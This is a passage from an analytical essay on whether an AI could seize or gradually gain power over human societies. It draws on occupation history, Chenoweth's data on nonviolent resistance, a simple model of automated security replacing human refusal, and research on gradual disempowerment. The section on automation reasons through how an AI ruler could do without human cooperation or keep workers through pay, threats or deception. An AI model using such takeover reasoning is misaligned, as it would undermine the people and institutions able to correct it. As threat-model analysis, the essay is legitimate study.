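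Occupiers that sought only security and left the country's politics alone succeeded in just one of seven cases, compared with six of 17 for those that also tried to create a new political system and a productive economy. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that occupation is easy once the occupier stops trying to govern well.

These results suggest that an AI planning to rule forever would have trouble, since it could hardly promise to leave. However, Edelstein left out the rulers it would most resemble. He defines an occupation as temporary from the start, so he excludes annexations, colonies and wartime conquests, as well as the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe, which lasted more than 40 years. The occupations that failed also didn't always end quickly. The United States occupied Haiti for 19 years, from 1915 to 1934, and Edelstein counts this as a failure partly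 because conditions there were getting worse when the Americans left. An AI with no voters at home might consider that long in power a success.

### Soldiers, officials and workers

Bad government can bring down a ruler because no human ruler can run a country alone. Citizens pay the taxes, officials decide how strictly to apply the law, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

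The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studies how often people defeat governments by withdrawing this cooperation. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win independence, of which 565 had ended. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

| Type of campaign | Full success | Limited success | Failure | Full success since 2010 |
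|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 51% | 16% | 33% | Under 34% |
| Violent | 26% | 12% | 61% | 8% |

Chenoweth attributes the advantage of nonviolent campaigns to their size and variety. A large movement is more likely to win over people whose help the ruler needs. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, professional associations and unions stopped cooperating with the regime.

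Governments may have become better at fighting back since 2010, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3% after 2010. Recent campaigns also rely more on demonstrations to show anger and less on strikes, which deprive the ruler of something useful.

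Researchers dispute how large the advantage of nonviolence is. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) made the claim of an advantage famous in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the book's data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and concluded that the book had misreported some results and that modest changes to the statistical models could remove the advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan posted corrections in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists a defence from August whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute matters more for which strategy protesters should choose than for whether bad rulers survive. On either side's reading, people sometimes bring down rulers who have most of the guns, but more often they fail.

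Many bad governments never face a serious campaign. North Korea's ruling family kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly far more. Robert Mugabe led Zimbabwe for 37 years, including a period of inflation so extreme that the country abandoned its own currency. The army removed him in 2017, mainly because of a struggle over who would succeed him. Such rulers depend on cooperation, but they can buy or force it from a fairly small group. To stay in power, they have to keep their generals loyal, which is a much narrower problem than ending poverty.

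### How much automation would an AI need?

An AI ruler might need even less human cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated country to an oil state. A government funded by oil doesn't have to tax its citizens much, so they have less influence over it. Taxes on the profits of AI companies could have the same effect. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers, and might let a government stop protests before they begin.

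We can use a simple model to see how much replacement would matter. Let a be the share of security work that machines do, and d the share of human police and soldiers who refuse orders in an uprising. The share of the work that still gets done is

a + (1 − a)(1 − d)

Suppose the ruler falls if less than 60% of the work gets done, and 80% of the humans refuse to do it. Without machines, only 20% gets done and the ruler falls. If machines do half the work, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the ruler just survives. Even if every human refused, the ruler would need machines to do only 60% of the work. These numbers are invented, but they show that human refusal could stop being decisive well before machines did everything.

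The model assumes that machines can replace people evenly across all work. In practice, people might control a step that everything else needs, such as running the power stations. A strike would then stop the machines even if they did 99% of the work. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies couldn't help an AI ruler if their servers lost power.

To do without people completely, an AI would need machines that could mine metals, generate electricity, make computer chips and repair one another. No economy works like this today. Controlling people by force would also take a lot of hardware. Japan had about 72 million inhabitants in 1945, roughly 160 for each soldier in the initial occupation force. At the same ratio, holding a world of 8.2 billion people would take about 51 million soldiers or robots. Even in Japan, the Americans worked through Japanese officials and reduced opposition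 by keeping the emperor.

Until an AI had enough machines to replace human workers, it would have to keep some people working for it. It could do this without settling policy disputes, such as those between tenants and landlords over rent, by paying workers, threatening them, or letting them think they were serving a human leader. This period could still be dangerous for the AI, because forced workers might sabotage the machines and paid ones might demand more.

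An AI that was indifferent to people's welfare would have no reason to solve their problems once it no longer needed people. It could still make mistakes like the foresters', and if it consisted of several systems with different goals, those systems could come into conflict over resources. But hunger among its subjects would be a problem for it only if they could act against the AI.

### Answers that nobody can show to be wrong

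AI may also gain power without seizing it. Levine fears that people will hand it over when AI can answer wicked problems quickly and cheaply. People already rely on results that no one person could check. Levine gives the example of models that combine thousands of research findings to estimate the effects of carbon emissions and the costs of reducing them.

Suppose a city asks an AI how to reduce poverty, and it answers in a minute when a committee would take a year. If poverty has risen slightly five years later, nobody can tell whether the advice was bad. If the AI had approved a bridge that then collapsed, the city would stop asking it about bridges. No single poverty result would discredit the AI or show that the committee was the better adviser, so the city may choose the faster one. The difficulty of judging advice about poverty makes the problem hard to solve, but it also helps the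 AI gain influence.

It also helps the AI's opponents, because nobody can prove the AI's answer was right. The Boston parents who defeated the school timetable could see at once what it would do to their mornings, and they didn't need to show that the algorithm had made an error. A small change in how an office ranks housing applications would attract less attention, and the people it harmed might have as much trouble explaining the harm as the Chicago farmers did. So people seem most likely to hand over decisions whose effects are slow or hard to see.

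*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how this kind of reliance could reinforce itself. Officials overwhelmed by wicked problems turn to language models. They can't easily detect the models' errors, so they trust the answers, check less and gradually lose the skill to decide for themselves. If many offices use similar models, they may all make the same mistake. Pilditch wrote that there was no evidence yet of AI reasoning better than people under uncertainty. That is now out of date for forecasting, where bots match professionals. But better advice would not necessarily break the cycle, because it would give officials a good reason to check even less.

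Officials already use AI for policy, though the public evidence consists mostly of individual cases:

- In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion.
- In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Rama kept the legal responsibility himself.
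- Earlier that year DOGE, the American cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The model read only the first part of each contract. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them.
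- In January 2026 journalists reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its chief lawyer had told staff the rules only had to be good enough.

Kristersson's habit is weak evidence, since leaders have always asked for second opinions. The contracts are more troubling, because deciding which services a veterans' health system can do without is partly a question of values, and officials used the model's answers even though some were plainly wrong. The Transportation Department's plan comes closest to what Levine fears, because speed was a large part of its appeal. None of these cases shows officials following an AI against their own judgement.

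In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that expectations of superhuman AI also contributed to the cost-cutting, because they encouraged people to think of bureaucracy as a matter of centralised coordination. If he is right, the belief that machines could soon run the government affected it before any machine could do so.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of society even if no AI tried to take it. They argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work, so they benefit from keeping people educated, healthy and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century.

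If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. The deliberate methods, such as strikes, also weaken as workers become less necessary, because a strike by people a company doesn't need costs it nothing. The companies that profit can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

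Trying to fix one part of this can make another part worse. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer needs them.

Citizens might not notice much wrong for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime could fall and public services improve, while elections continued and politicians increasingly asked AI what the law should say. An AI could therefore gain power while governing well by most ordinary measures. The danger is that people would have no way to correct it if it later governed badly.

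Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that speeds the process up. People who lose their jobs or influence can organise, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička also compares expectations about AI to a bank run, because people who expect AI to take over may start serious conflicts before it can, a break he calls a "social singularity".

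He is right that people are unlikely to accept this quietly, but their resistance may not succeed. The campaigns that Chenoweth counted won less often after 2010, even though governments still depended heavily on human soldiers and workers. Resistance would presumably work best early, while strikes were still disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the hope that the state will correct the economy, or that culture will correct the state. The follow-up post *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* replies that a declining need for humans weakens all three at the same time.

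Another critic, commenting on the Alignment Forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humanity as a whole losing control is less likely than a few humans, or AIs that deliberately seek power, ending up with it. This is plausible, and a small group with automated police could govern badly for a long time whether or not its AI had goals of its own. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the disempowerment argument depends on institutions already serving people well enough to correct their own mistakes. People whose institutions don't do this would start with weaker defences.

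Stopping the process would itself be a wicked problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Each restriction reduces the benefits of AI, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. Governments would also have to agree on how much human influence is enough, without an accepted way to measure it.
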